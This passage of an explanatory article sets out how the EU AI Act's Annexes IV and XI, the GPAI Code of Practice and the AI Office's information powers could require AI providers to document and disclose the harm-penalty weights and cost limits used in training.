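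What the training reports for GLM-4.5, OLMo and Kimi disclose about KL penalties concerns drift, not harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has two annexes that could cover a harm penalty. *Annex IV* applies to high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment or safety components in regulated products. It requires providers to document "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the key design choices with their rationale. They must also document any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and relevant changes over the system's life. Annex IV requires dated and signed test logs but does not mention training logs.

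These duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment available on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers of systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

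Annex XI applies to general-purpose models, including large language models. It also covers what the model is designed to optimise for, the relevance of the parameters and the reasons for key design choices, but it has no clause on trade-offs. For models that pose systemic risk, it adds a description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

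A harm penalty is part of what training optimises, so both annexes could reasonably cover it. But neither mentions penalty weights or cost limits, and a provider might argue that a general description is enough.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form* for the information the Act requires. The form recommends 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and 200 words on how and why the provider made key design choices. Its sample answer describes training on human preferences for 10 epochs "to align the model with human values". A provider could follow that example and leave out every weight in the training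 objective.

The safety chapter has stricter requirements, but the European Commission says it applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), these providers give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe the training method, how the provider intends the model to prioritise different principles, and every safety mitigation with its limitations. If further training materially changes the model, the provider must update the report, normally before releasing the new version. The update must include a dated list of changes.

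Providers must also keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least 10 years after release, and keep track of key decisions about risk. If a provider uses constrained training to reduce a systemic risk, loosening the cost limit could well count as one of those decisions. The chapter does not cover ordinary trade-offs between helpfulness and minor harms.

*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, argues for a strict interpretation of the rule on priorities, under which providers would have to state how a model should handle significant conflicts, such as one between honesty and withholding dangerous information. Auditors could then compare the stated intention with the training record. They might find, for example, that a specification put safety first but the logged cost limit was too loose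 to affect training.

### Who could ask for the record

The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest access to information about general-purpose models. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include a log of λ, provided the Commission can explain why it needs one. *Article 92* also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model, including its source code, which might settle questions about normalisation that a log leaves open.

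For the AI systems it supervises directly, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data. The Digital Omnibus also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Office's requests. A provider that submitted only its most flattering run might therefore risk a fine, depending on what the Office had asked for.

Other organisations have more limited ways to get this information. National authorities can ask the AI Office to request items from the documentation form. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation through the authorities that supervise high-risk systems. Companies that build products on someone else's model do not receive the form's entries on training design. But if their product is high-risk, they must have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information they need to comply,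 and they could try to include the penalty record in that agreement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A future request about safety could cover harm penalties, especially if the provider had listed constrained training among its mitigations.
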